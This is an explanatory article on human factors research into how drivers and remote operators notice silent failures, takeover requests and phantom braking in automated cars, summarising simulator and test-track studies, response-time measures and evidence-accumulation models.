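# How human operators detect critical faults in automated driving and respond in time

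## What must a person do when automated driving fails, and how is the response measured?

Automated driving is the sustained control of a road vehicle's steering and speed by hardware and software. Every system now on the road works only within limits, and its sensors, computers and brakes can fail. When a system reaches its limits or a part fails, the outcome may depend on a driver behind the wheel or an employee monitoring the vehicle remotely. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have measured how quickly these people notice the problem and how well they respond.

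The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). But nearly all the automated cars that private buyers can get still need a driver, so it still matters how people respond when the automation fails. FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against underestimating the demands on users who have to supervise these systems.

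### The people who may have to respond

What a person has to do depends on the level of automation, which ranges from 0 to 5. The levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary industry document that regulators and researchers use widely.

In partial automation (Level 2), such as Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. SAE International calls the driver's job supervising, which means monitoring the system, correcting its mistakes, and handling any driving it does not cover, all without waiting for an alert.

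In conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives and watches the road within set limits. The driver may read or watch a film, but must take over when the car signals a takeover request. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) lists three such systems on sale as of August 2025, from Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW, all for slow traffic on motorways or similar divided roads. The Honda signals the request with indicator lights that turn orange and blink, and the Mercedes uses red lights on the steering wheel, a chime and a tightening seat belt.

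This driver is on call, which SAE International distinguishes from monitoring. In its example, a person can notice a telephone ringing without having watched it. The driver must be "receptive" to takeover requests and to failures that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a tyre blowing out.

Level 4 vehicles need no driver on call, because they must be able to reach a minimal-risk condition (a stable, stopped state) by themselves. The people who may still have to respond often sit at a remote desk, and their job takes different forms:

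- Remote monitoring means watching the vehicle from afar.
- Remote assistance means advising it while it drives itself. When a vehicle cannot find a way past unexpected roadworks, for instance, the assistant can supply a new path, and the vehicle then follows that path on its own.
- Remote driving means steering and braking the vehicle directly, in real time.

These roles are duties, and people do not always perform them. A driver who has stopped paying attention to the road is still the driver under SAE International's definitions. Much of the research examines how people's actual behavior differs from these duties.

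### Limits, faults and false alarms

A conditionally automated car may issue a takeover request even when nothing has broken, such as when it comes up to a crash scene in a motorway traffic jam and cannot drive around it. This is an announced limit. Faded lane markings can also lead to a request. In one of SAE International's examples, the car bridges a short gap in the markings using its map and the position of the vehicle ahead, then issues a request when a longer gap follows. Some limits are predictable, and a car can signal them early. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) describes how the UN regulation on automated lane keeping separates planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as a load that has fallen off a lorry.

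In an announced technical fault, a part has failed and the car has detected it. If a radar sensor becomes unreliable on a conditionally automated car, for example, the car issues a takeover request, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds so that the driver can take back control in an orderly way. Simpler systems may not give the driver this time. If a camera fails on a car that only assists with steering, the system may show a message and switch off at the same moment.

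In a silent failure, the person gets no alert. SAE International gives the example of a partially automated car in stop-and-go traffic with a faulty brake caliper, which makes the car pull slightly to the left whenever it brakes. The driver can detect the fault only from the car's movement. Another example is a cruise control that does not hold its distance to the vehicle ahead in a bend. That system may have no defect, and SAE International uses the term "system failure" only for malfunctions, not for brief lapses caused by the limits of the design. The distinction makes little difference to the driver, who gets no warning and has to correct the car either way.

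People must also deal with false alarms and needless automatic actions. For example, a driverless vehicle may stop because it detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant must then recognise through the vehicle's cameras that the object is a harmless empty bag, and tell the vehicle to proceed. Huang and Pitts (2022) pointed out that drivers may also mistake a genuine but very early takeover request for a false alarm, which becomes dangerous if they decide not to respond.

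### From the alert to the first action

Karakaya describes the usual model of what happens after a takeover request, which has a mental and a physical process. Mentally, the driver shifts attention away from the book or phone, looks back at the road, works out what is going on, and chooses what to do. Physically, the driver puts the phone down, returns to a driving posture, and moves hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals. Both processes lead to the driver carrying out the chosen action.

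Because both strands run at the same time, adding up the durations of the separate steps gives the wrong total, and a driver can look ready before being ready. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, cites work by Zeeb and colleagues (2016) in which drivers grasped the wheel quickly while their situation awareness was still poor. The usual definition of situation awareness, by the engineer Mica Endsley, is perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

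Lu tried to measure how long people take to grasp the traffic around them. In the laboratory, 34 people watched clips of simulated traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then rebuilt the scene by placing cars on a screen. They judged the number of cars better the longer they watched, up to a plateau between 7 and 12 seconds. Nobody had to drive, so this is not a takeover time, and counting cars is about the simplest part of understanding traffic. Choosing the right action is harder. In a second study, 32 people watched similar clips, some of which showed a car ahead slowing to a standstill, and said whether they would brake, swerve or leave the automation alone. After 9 seconds of viewing, they chose correctly in only 75% of the hazardous scenes.

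A silent failure changes how this sequence begins. A supervising driver should already have eyes on the road, so the first step is noticing that the car is behaving wrongly. Under Lu's distinction between monitoring transitions and control transitions, a driver can start watching the road without taking control.

### Timing the response

Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input. If there is no request, it runs from the critical event, and the researcher has to decide when that event began. If a brake sticks, for example, timing could start when it sticks or when the car first visibly leaves its path, and the later start will give a shorter time for the same response.

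Researchers also disagree about when to stop timing the response. An international standard, ISO 21959, sets the end at "the start of manual driving". *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found two interpretations of that phrase. Some researchers stop timing when the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands back on the wheel. Others wait for the first conscious input, which they commonly define as more than 2 degrees of steering-wheel angle or more than 10% of brake-pedal travel.

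In a driving-simulator experiment, Gold and colleagues (2013) tested two time budgets. A time budget is the interval between the takeover request and the moment the car reaches the hazard or the limit of its ability. Karakaya reports the mean eye and hand reaction times from that experiment, and Liang and colleagues report the mean times to a deliberate input.

| Where the clock stops | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
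| --- | --- | --- |
| Eyes on the road | 0.69 s | 0.94 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.45 s | 1.79 s |
| First deliberate input | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |

With the longer time budget, the same drivers' takeover time is 1.1 seconds shorter if timing stops when their hands reach the wheel rather than at a later action. At the experiment's speed of 120 km/h, a car covers about 37 metres in that time. If one study reports a "takeover time" of 1.8 seconds and another reports 2.9 seconds, their drivers may therefore have been equally fast.

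Liang and colleagues prefer to measure response time up to the driver's deliberate input. One reason is that, in earlier studies they cite, the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly varied between scenarios, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. Timing that ends when the hands reach the wheel could therefore easily miss the effect of a harder traffic situation.

The 2-degree and 10% thresholds are conventions too, and they do not suit every experiment. Karakaya studied cars that could steer themselves to a stop, so a turning wheel did not prove that the driver had turned it. He counted steering as the driver's only if it departed from the car's own steering by 2 degrees for at least one second. He also counted any pedal pressure above zero, because his simulator gave no signal when a foot rested on the pedal. Researchers who use a threshold can infer intention only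 from the size of a movement, and a startled stamp on the brake passes 10% just as a deliberate press does.

The time budget is easier to define, at least when there is a request. It is the distance to the hazard divided by the car's speed, assuming the car stays in its lane at that speed. At 120 km/h, a 7-second budget is about 233 metres. Subtracting the takeover time gives the time left for the manoeuvre itself. In the Gold experiment, the average driver had about 4.1 seconds left out of 7, or 2.9 out of 5. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses, so a budget that suits the average driver will be too short for some people. A silent failure has no time budget in this sense, because no request starts the countdown.

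### Measuring errors

Drivers can respond quickly and still make errors. The simplest measures of error are collisions and lane departures. Many experiments produce few of either, so researchers also measure how close the driver came to one.

The most common such measure is the smallest time to collision. Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, so a car 40 metres behind a stationary lorry and approaching it at 20 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Researchers record the lowest value during the event. The simple formula breaks down when the vehicle ahead is braking, and Karakaya uses an enhanced version for moving obstacles that includes acceleration:

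ETTC = [−Δv − √(Δv² − 2·Δa·Δs)] / Δa

Here Δs is the gap, and Δv and Δa are the speed and acceleration of the vehicle ahead minus those of the driver's own car. If two cars are travelling at the same speed, 32 metres apart, and the one in front starts braking at 4 metres per second squared, the closing speed at that instant is zero. The simple formula therefore predicts no collision, while the enhanced one predicts a collision in 4 seconds.

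Peak acceleration measures how violent the response was. Karakaya combines braking and swerving by taking the square root of the sum of the squared longitudinal and lateral accelerations, so a driver who brakes at 6 metres per second squared while swerving at 4 scores about 7.2. It makes sense to read this figure alongside the smallest time to collision, because a driver can keep that time long enough to look comfortable by braking very hard. Liang and colleagues cite Radlmayr and colleagues (2018) for the objection that such a response is abrupt and unpleasant for the person in the car.

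An intervention is a steering or pedal input that a person makes while the automation is still in control. Researchers count missed interventions, where the person should have acted but did not, and needless ones, where the person acted although the automation was handling the situation. A driver who never responds has no takeover time, so a study that reports only the average takeover time omits the worst performances. Needless interventions can also do harm. In Karakaya's experiments, a driver who steered against the car while it was steering itself to a stop could destabilize it.

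Researchers have no agreed set of measures for how well a takeover goes. Liang and colleagues listed 38 indicators and concluded that studies can even contradict each other because they lack a common criterion.

### Simulators, test tracks and hidden drivers

In a driving simulator, researchers can stage the same sensor failure at the same moment for every participant, and crashes hurt no one. Simulators are therefore well suited to comparing time budgets and studying collisions. But Liang and colleagues point out that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

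Most of these experiments also simplify the handover. According to Karakaya, they generally switch the automation off at the moment of the takeover request, so every later movement of the wheel or pedals comes from the driver. A real conditionally automated car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, and during that time it can be hard to tell the driver's inputs from the car's.

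On a test track, participants feel a real vehicle pull, brake and lean, and researchers can stage a fault with soft obstacles and no other traffic. However, participants know they are on a closed course and may expect something to happen.

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden human drives the car in ordinary traffic while the participant believes it is automated. This lets researchers observe how people behave with a system that has not been built yet. Jarosch (2020) and Feldhütter (2021) used this method alongside simulators to study tired drivers. It suits questions about fatigue, attention and the return to the controls, but researchers cannot responsibly have the hidden driver steer toward a real collision to test whether the participant notices.

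## How does a driver notice a fault that the car does not announce?

The cues that reveal a silent failure depend on what has failed. If the steering fails, the car drifts towards the edge of its lane or turns too little in a bend. If the speed control fails, the vehicle ahead looks larger and larger, and the driver does not feel the car slow down as it normally would. If a system switches off without sounding an alarm, a symbol on the dashboard may also change.

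Drivers can easily miss a visual alert or a missing deceleration. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) count a purely visual alert as a silent failure whenever the icon is outside the driver's view. A missing deceleration is hard to notice because the driver feels no change. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead while the driver steers. When it brakes hard, drivers feel the car slow and look up at the road, according to two earlier studies cited in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2019). If the system fails to brake, a driver who is looking elsewhere doesn't get that prompt.

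Adaptive cruise control twice failed to brake in a simulator, and Bianchi Piccinini's team then asked 49 drivers what had first alarmed them. Twenty-seven said the system had not handled the situation as they expected, mostly because it did not slow down. Another 12 had noticed the gap closing too far or too fast. Nine had not noticed any failure, and one described a fault that had not occurred. The drivers answered from memory after the drive, and the categories overlap because several people mentioned both the shrinking gap and the failure to brake. Still, most drivers seem to have compared the car's behavior with what they thought it should be doing.

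### How quickly the image of the car ahead grows

Drivers cannot measure the closing speed directly, but they can see the image of the vehicle ahead growing, which researchers call looming. A vehicle of width W at distance D fills an angle of about W/D radians. If the gap closes at speed v, that angle grows at a rate of about

W × v / D²

When a driver approaches a car 1.8 metres wide at a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the visual angle the car fills grows by 0.0025 radians (about 0.14 degrees) per second at 60 metres and 0.01 radians (about 0.57 degrees) per second at 30 metres. The rate quadruples when the distance halves, so a closing gap can look almost static for a long time and then suddenly become obvious.

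Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives tau, which is roughly the time to collision. The driver can judge tau without knowing the vehicle's size or distance. Models of braking often use the inverse of tau, which rises as a collision gets closer. In the example, the inverse is 0.08 per second at 60 metres and 0.17 per second at 30 metres.

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues describe a model by Seppelt and Lee (2015) in which a driver using adaptive cruise control brakes 1.5 seconds after inverse tau reaches 0.25 per second, which corresponds to a time to collision of 4 seconds. Neither distance in the example meets that threshold. The gap would have to close to 20 metres, where the image grows at 0.0225 radians per second, and the driver would brake at 12.5 metres. The eye can probably detect slower growth than this threshold for responding requires, so a driver may see the gap closing well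 before treating it as a reason to act.

### How evidence builds up until the driver brakes

A fixed threshold takes no account of how long the driver has been watching the image grow. In the models that Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested, evidence accumulates over time instead:

dA/dt = k × ε(t) − m + noise

The driver brakes when the accumulated evidence, A, reaches 1. The term ε is the difference between the looming the driver sees and the looming the driver expects, both measured as inverse tau. The gain k sets how strongly that difference counts, and m stands for all other evidence for or against braking. A small difference that lasts a long time can therefore trigger the same response as a large, brief one.

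The researchers proposed two explanations for why drivers brake later when adaptive cruise control fails:

- **Looming prediction.** The driver expects some looming, because a working system also lets the gap shrink a little before it slows the car. Only the looming beyond that expected amount counts as evidence.
- **Lower gain.** Supervising a machine makes the driver less alert. The driver expects no looming at all, but each bit of it adds less evidence.

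A simplified example shows how both produce a delay. Inverse tau stays at 0.2 per second, there is no noise, and k is 4.8 and m is 0.025, the values the researchers later fitted to their data. The driver brakes after 1.1 seconds if they expect no looming, and after 2.2 seconds if they expect half of that looming from a working system. If they expect none but the gain, k, falls to the fitted value of 1.6, they brake after 3.4 seconds.

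### When adaptive cruise control fails to brake

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested these explanations in October 2017, in a moving-base driving simulator in Gothenburg. Forty-nine drivers followed a white van at 100 km/h on two drives of about 25 minutes each. On the first drive they used ordinary cruise control, which never braked for the van, so they had to brake themselves. On the second they used adaptive cruise control, which kept a gap of 2.5 seconds, or about 69 metres.

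The van braked six times on each drive. On the second drive, the adaptive system did not respond the third and sixth times, and the car continued at 100 km/h. The researchers staged the braking where the road had a single lane and a barrier, so that drivers would brake rather than swerve. They did not warn the drivers about the failures.

Drivers braked later when the adaptive system failed than when they used ordinary cruise control. This effect was very consistent, accounting for 88% of the variation left after the researchers separated out the other factors. With either system, drivers braked sooner when the van slowed harder.

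The fitted models matched the average reaction times fairly well, so they give a rough estimate of the delay. With the van braking at 3.5 metres per second squared and the noise left out, the equation gives a brake reaction time of about 2.8 seconds with ordinary cruise control. The lower-gain version gives about 4.5 seconds for a silent failure of the adaptive system. By then the gap has shrunk to about 35 metres, compared with 56 metres when the driver brakes with ordinary cruise control. If the driver never braked, the car would hit the van after 6.3 seconds.

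M. S. Young and colleagues found a similar delay in an experiment with a system that controlled both speed and steering. When the system did not react to a braking vehicle ahead, drivers braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than in manual driving (cited in Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*).

The data did not settle which explanation is right. The lower-gain model scored better on the Akaike information criterion (260.4 against 266.4, where lower is better), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable parameters. This was mainly because it reproduced more of the wide spread in reaction times. However, the researchers had to refit its gain to the failures themselves. The looming-prediction model predicted the average reaction times for the failures well using only parameters from the ordinary cruise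 control drive, which is a harder test.

The lower-gain model also implies that the delay shrinks markedly as the van brakes harder. The data showed a trend in that direction, but the effect was not statistically significant. Nobody measured the drivers' alertness, which may not fall much in 25 minutes. Both explanations could also be true, since a driver could be drowsy and still expect the car to brake.

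### When the steering drifts

For steering faults, the counterpart of time to collision is the time until the car leaves its lane. Mole and colleagues varied this time in a fixed-base simulator at the University of Leeds. Twenty people each completed 192 trials, supervising an automated car on a bend at 8 metres per second (about 18 mph) with their hands resting loosely on the wheel. In each trial, the researchers added a steady error to the car's turning. The most severe fault would have taken the car off the road in 2.2 seconds and the mildest in 19.5. Participants took control by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

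For every extra second before the car would leave the road, people took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond and kept the other 0.36 seconds as additional margin. Their fitted averages for four faults, without any other task, come out as follows:

| Time until the car leaves the road | Average response time | Time left at the response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
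| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

The results fall between a fixed reaction time, which would make the middle column constant, and a response when the car is a fixed time from the edge, which would make the last column constant. Mole and colleagues would expect this pattern if people accumulate evidence of a steering error in the same way as evidence of looming.

Response times also varied more for milder faults. About 61% of the variation was between trials by the same person, and about 35% was between people. These shares are approximate because there were only 20 participants, but they suggest that excluding slow drivers would remove only part of the risk, since drivers who usually respond in time will occasionally be late.

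The shape of the road affects how visible a steering fault is. *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) tested 30 drivers on a 70 mph motorway in a moving simulator, also at Leeds. ("NDRTs" are non-driving-related tasks.) The automation switched off without an alert 12 times per driver. Each time, the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, and the only other change in the car was to the status display on the dashboard.

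Drivers took back control after an average of 1.5 seconds on curves and 2.4 seconds on straights. When a car loses its automation on a curve, its heading soon stops matching the road, but on a straight it can look almost normal for a while.

### What distraction does to detection

In both of their conditions, Louw and colleagues asked drivers to read words aloud from roadside signs, which kept them looking at the road. On one of the two drives, participants also had to find and touch the upward-pointing arrow in a grid of 16 on a screen in the centre console. They noticed every one of the 360 failures eventually, but the arrow task slowed them down. Average takeover time was about 2.2 seconds with the task and 1.5 without it. (One sentence of the published results attaches these averages to the opposite conditions, but the abstract and the discussion both state that the task made drivers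 slower.)

The arrow task also reduced safety. The centre of the car left its lane 50 times in 356 valid cases, 35 times with the arrow task and 15 times without it.

Eye tracking suggests why. In the 10 seconds before a failure, drivers doing the arrow task directed half of their fixations at the centre console and 34% at the road ahead. Without the task, about 75% went to the road. In the 2 seconds after a failure, the status display's share of fixations rose from 9% to 25% with the arrow task and from 19% to 33% without it, apparently because drivers were checking whether the automation was still on. The display helped them confirm a suspicion, but it also took their eyes off the road while the car was drifting. Schwarz, Gaspar and colleagues (2023), in *Silent failure detection in partial automation as a function of visual attentiveness*, also treat visual attention as a factor in whether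 drivers detect these faults.

A purely mental task has a smaller effect. In half of the trials in the Mole experiment, participants listened to a stream of spoken letters and pressed a button when they heard either of two target letters. On the four faults that the researchers repeated, this task slowed responses by 0.19 seconds on average and made their timing about 10% more variable. At the same level of urgency, participants doing the task turned the wheel about 12% less in their first correction.

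A small increase in the average response time can make late responses much more common. Mole and colleagues used their fitted model to estimate how often drivers would respond too late, which they defined as less than half a second before the car leaves its lane. For a fault that would take the car out of its lane in 2 seconds, they estimated that drivers would respond too late in 1.3% of failures without the listening task and 4.4% with it.

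Louw and colleagues cite a March 2018 crash as an example of visual distraction. An Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian after its software misclassified her and did not identify the need to brake until a second before impact. The safety driver was responsible for monitoring the road but was watching a show on a phone. Visual distraction does not explain every late response. In the 15 lane departures without the arrow task, the drivers were mostly watching the road, and in other experiments some drivers looked straight at a hazard and did not act.

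### Getting the hands back to the wheel

After noticing a steering fault, a driver whose hands are in their lap still has to move them to the wheel. Paula and colleagues measured this step with 32 people in a moving-base simulator in Ingolstadt. They wanted data for accident investigators, who usually assume the reaction times of drivers steering manually.

The researchers based the fault on test drives with Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. Regulations limit the sideways acceleration such systems may apply when steering, so a car can run wide in a tight bend. In the simulator, the partially automated car drove without error for 8.7 kilometres, then failed to follow a bend with a radius of 190 metres. It crossed the centre line when an oncoming car was 140 metres away, and a warning appeared 0.35 seconds later.

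One participant had been steering manually through the bend. The other 31 all entered the oncoming lane and stayed there for an average of 1.9 seconds and 40 metres. In the questionnaire, they all reported recognising the need to intervene when the car was close to the line or about to cross it, which was too late to stay in their lane. Experience with driver assistance made no significant difference.

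At the moment of crossing, 29 of the 31 had their hands off the wheel, on or between their knees. The researchers divided the reaction into three parts, starting when the left front tyre touched the line:

- 0.37 seconds on average until the hands first moved
- 0.44 seconds of "hands-on time", from that movement until the driver had turned the wheel by 5 degrees
- 0.65 seconds until the wheel reached its largest angle

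They combined these into a steering reaction time of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, compared with the 0.6 to 1.2 seconds that experts expect in manual driving. The 1.18 to 1.74 range comes from adding up the confidence limits for the averages, so individual drivers would vary more. The reaction time also includes the time to turn the wheel fully, which takeover time does not. The first two parts come to about 0.8 seconds, which is short partly because the researchers started timing only when the fault was already plain to see.

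The time drivers need to get their hands to the wheel explains some of the difference in response time between automated and manual driving, but perhaps not all of it. In a study by Shen and colleagues, cited by Paula and colleagues, drivers met a sudden crosswind on a straight simulated road. Those using partial automation took an average of 1.27 seconds to steer, while those driving manually took 0.69. This 0.58-second gap is larger than the 0.44 seconds that people in Ingolstadt needed to get their hands to the wheel and start steering, or the 0.3 seconds in an earlier study by Damböck. The remainder may be the time drivers need to recognise that the car will not correct itself.

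### False emergency braking

In a second scenario, the same 32 participants experienced "phantom braking", in which the emergency braking system reacts to an obstacle that is not in the car's path. The partially automated car braked at 5 metres per second squared for a vehicle ahead that had moved into a left-turn lane, while a truck followed behind. A visual warning and a sound accompanied the braking, but they signalled a collision that was not going to happen, so the drivers still had to work out for themselves that the system was wrong.

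Drivers could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but only seven of the 32 did so before the car stopped. Of the other 25, seven pressed the brake, nine put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, and nine did not move their foot.

Half of the participants had received a sheet, based on the manufacturers' manuals, explaining how to override it. They did no better than the rest, and six of the nine who never moved a foot came from that group. Paula and colleagues gave the sheet only to participants who had experience with driver assistance, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the instructions from that of experience, but neither produced a clear benefit.

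The seven successful drivers reacted more slowly than they had in the bend. They took an average of 0.82 seconds to move their foot and another 1.09 seconds to press the pedal, and five of them hesitated. In that time, a car braking at this rate loses about 34 km/h. Drivers are well practised at steering back into a lane, but accelerating while a collision warning sounds goes against their habits. Refusing to accelerate may also be reasonable, because a driver who cannot tell within a second or two whether the obstacle is real risks a frontal collision by accelerating and a rear-end collision by letting the car brake.

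### Expecting a fault

Participants in most of these experiments had some reason to expect trouble, which made them faster. Louw and colleagues had told their drivers that the automation would fail, and takeover times still dropped from 2.2 seconds for the first failure of a given type to 1.6 seconds for the third. In the Gothenburg experiment, people braked sooner at the second silent failure than at the first, while their times with ordinary cruise control did not change significantly. The first failure apparently made them rely less on the system.

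Before fitting their models to the new data, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues set the parameters using five earlier experiments in which the braking took drivers completely by surprise. With those parameters, the models gave reaction times 0.7 to 0.9 seconds too long. The researchers thought surprise was probably an important reason, though the earlier experiments differed in other ways too. They also suspected that their own drivers, who had already responded to six braking events on the first drive, were more prepared than people on a real road would be.

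The surroundings can create the same kind of expectation. In the University of Toronto thesis *Human Automation Coordination*, Hopkins (2019) used a driving simulator to compare failures that followed an external cue with failures that did not. Drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner and had better situation awareness when there was a cue. They also took over better with displays that warned of a failure or continuously showed how reliable the automation was.

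### Why lane departures ranged from almost none to everyone

The three steering experiments produced very different rates of lane departure. Drivers left the lane in 0.25% of trials in Mole's experiment, in 14% of cases in Louw's, and in every case in Paula's experiment on the Ingolstadt bend. The rates differ partly because the researchers defined a departure differently. Mole and colleagues treated the car as a single point, and Louw and colleagues counted a departure when the centre of the car left the lane. Paula and colleagues counted one as soon as a front tyre touched the line, when the centre of a car 1.8 metres wide is still about 0.9 metres inside the lane.

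The severity of the fault explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Mole's participants drove slowly, had their hands on the wheel and often had more than 4 seconds to respond. In the Ingolstadt study, the car gave little visible sign of trouble until it was almost at the lane line, and nearly all the drivers then had to take hold of the wheel before they could steer. They recognised the problem so late that even a very quick driver could not have kept the car in its lane.

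Drivers in these experiments responded faster to severe faults but had less margin for error. Louw's drivers took over almost a second sooner on curves than on straights, yet 32 of their 50 lane departures happened on curves. Braking follows the same pattern. If the van in the Gothenburg experiment brakes at 4.0 metres per second squared instead of 3.0, the fitted lower-gain model predicts that drivers would brake about 0.7 seconds sooner, but the collision would also come 0.9 seconds sooner. A short response time in an experiment on silent failures may therefore depend more on how obvious and dangerous the fault was than on how alert the driver was.

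Some ordinary faults on real roads would be about as severe as the worst in these experiments. If a car in the middle of its lane suddenly goes straight on in a bend, its centre leaves the lane after about √(R × w) / v, where R is the radius of the bend, w the lane width and v the speed. In Mole and colleagues' two examples for British roads with lanes 3.65 metres wide, the driver has 1.6 seconds on a rural bend of 500 metres radius at 60 mph, and 2.7 seconds on a motorway bend of 2,000 metres radius at 70 mph.

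Mole and colleagues' participants could have handled most such faults, but they were expecting them and had no traffic to deal with. When the researchers added one second to the response time in their model, roughly the delay that surprise caused in earlier studies of announced takeovers, the car left its lane in more than 75% of failures on both bends. The extra second is an assumption, and the lack of motion and engine noise in the simulator may already have slowed participants' responses. Even so, a one-second delay on bends like these could make drivers usually respond too late to a fault they would otherwise usually handle.

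## Why do drivers who see the hazard sometimes fail to act?

A driver can miss a hazard by looking elsewhere, or look straight at an object without recognising that it lies in the car's path. A driver can also see the obstacle clearly and still wait, expecting the car to brake or steer around it. Researchers call this an expectation mismatch, because the car doesn't do what the driver predicted. All of these errors can end in the same crash, so to tell them apart, researchers need to know where the driver looked, when the driver first reacted, and what the driver thought the car would do.

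### Crashing with eyes on the road

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) describe three test-track experiments near Gothenburg with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on developing automated driving. Each participant supervised a partially automated car as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The automated car kept its lane and distance almost perfectly for about 30 minutes, apart from one staged drift in the second experiment. Then the car ahead swerved around either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable car in the lane.

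Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later used video to time drivers' responses in the second and third experiments, in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. The object first came into view when it was about 11 seconds ahead. The lead car then hid it again, and swerved to reveal it when the participant's car was about 3 seconds (60 metres) away.

In the first experiment, with 30 people, the car braked for the object by itself. Only six people steered, and only one did so before the braking began. The researchers ran two more experiments, in which the car neither braked nor gave a warning, to find out whether the others would have acted if they had needed to.

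They also added supervision reminders. If a driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, the instrument display showed a reminder to watch the road, and the alerts became more urgent with further lapses. In the third experiment, half of the participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and received a reminder if they let go for more than 5 seconds.

The instructions also became clearer. Participants in the second experiment read a two-page manual that described the car's limits and made them responsible for safety. Those in the third took a 30-minute class, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer to avoid them.

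| Instructions | Reminders | Object | Crashed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Class | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Car | 5 of 15 |

Twenty-one of the 76 people (28%) hit the object, and the groups did not differ significantly. Pipkorn's team reported that all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last 2 seconds.

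In interviews, the drivers who crashed said most often that they had trusted the car or had realised too late that they needed to act. One recalled thinking "no it might handle this". Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis by Gustavsson and colleagues (2018), in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, despite the instructions.

### Does holding the wheel help?

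Regulators have to decide whether drivers of partially automated cars may let go of the wheel. European rules from 2017 required a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, while most US states had no specific ban on hands-free driving. Hussain, Large and Harvey note that recent legislation has begun to relax the requirement.

In the third Gothenburg experiment, 30 people had to hold the wheel and 30 did not. Nearly all of the first group complied, but they did not steer earlier. Their median steering response came 1.31 seconds before they reached the object, compared with 1.58 seconds for people who could let go, a difference that was not statistically significant. Seven people crashed in the group that could let go, and nine crashed in the group that had to hold the wheel. Of those nine, seven already had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the collision.

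With only 30 people in each group, these counts don't rule out an effect of the requirement. The approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 16 percentage points fewer crashes with the requirement to 29 points more.

Holding the wheel may help more when the steering fails. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study by Llaneras and colleagues (2017) in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning. More drivers corrected the drift when the system required them to put their hands on the wheel after they ignored reminders to look at the road. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel can save the time that those in the Ingolstadt bend experiment spent reaching for it, but it cannot speed up a driver who has not yet decided to act.

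### How a good drive builds trust

After the event, the Gothenburg participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the car to handle it. Pipkorn and colleagues classed 46 people as high-trust and 26 as low-trust. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, making up 46% of it. High-trust drivers also steered later, at a median of 1.10 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.91 seconds for low-trust drivers.

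Pipkorn's team explains the delay with the looming-prediction idea of Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, according to which drivers who expect the car to brake wait longer before acting. But participants rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a bag without steering may report high trust to make sense of it. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore report that trust was associated with crashing but do not claim that it caused the crashes.

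Several drivers who crashed said they trusted the car because it had driven so steadily until then. Victor and colleagues suggest that such experience may override what drivers learn in training. In their second experiment, however, drivers saw the car make an error and still crashed at a similar rate. About 15 minutes before the bag appeared, the car drifted slowly into the next lane, and six of the 16 participants did nothing. Five of the 16 later hit the bag, about the same proportion as among drivers whose car had made no errors. Perhaps they regained their trust within 15 minutes, or perhaps they learned nothing from a steering error about how the car handles obstacles. The researchers did not vary the length of the drive, so the experiments cannot show how much a longer fault-free period adds to the risk.

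A simulator experiment by Itoh (2012) suggests that drivers can come to expect too much of automation after seeing it work. Some drivers who had repeatedly seen adaptive cruise control brake behind vehicles slowing to a stop seem to have concluded that it would also brake for a vehicle that was already stationary, which it could not do.

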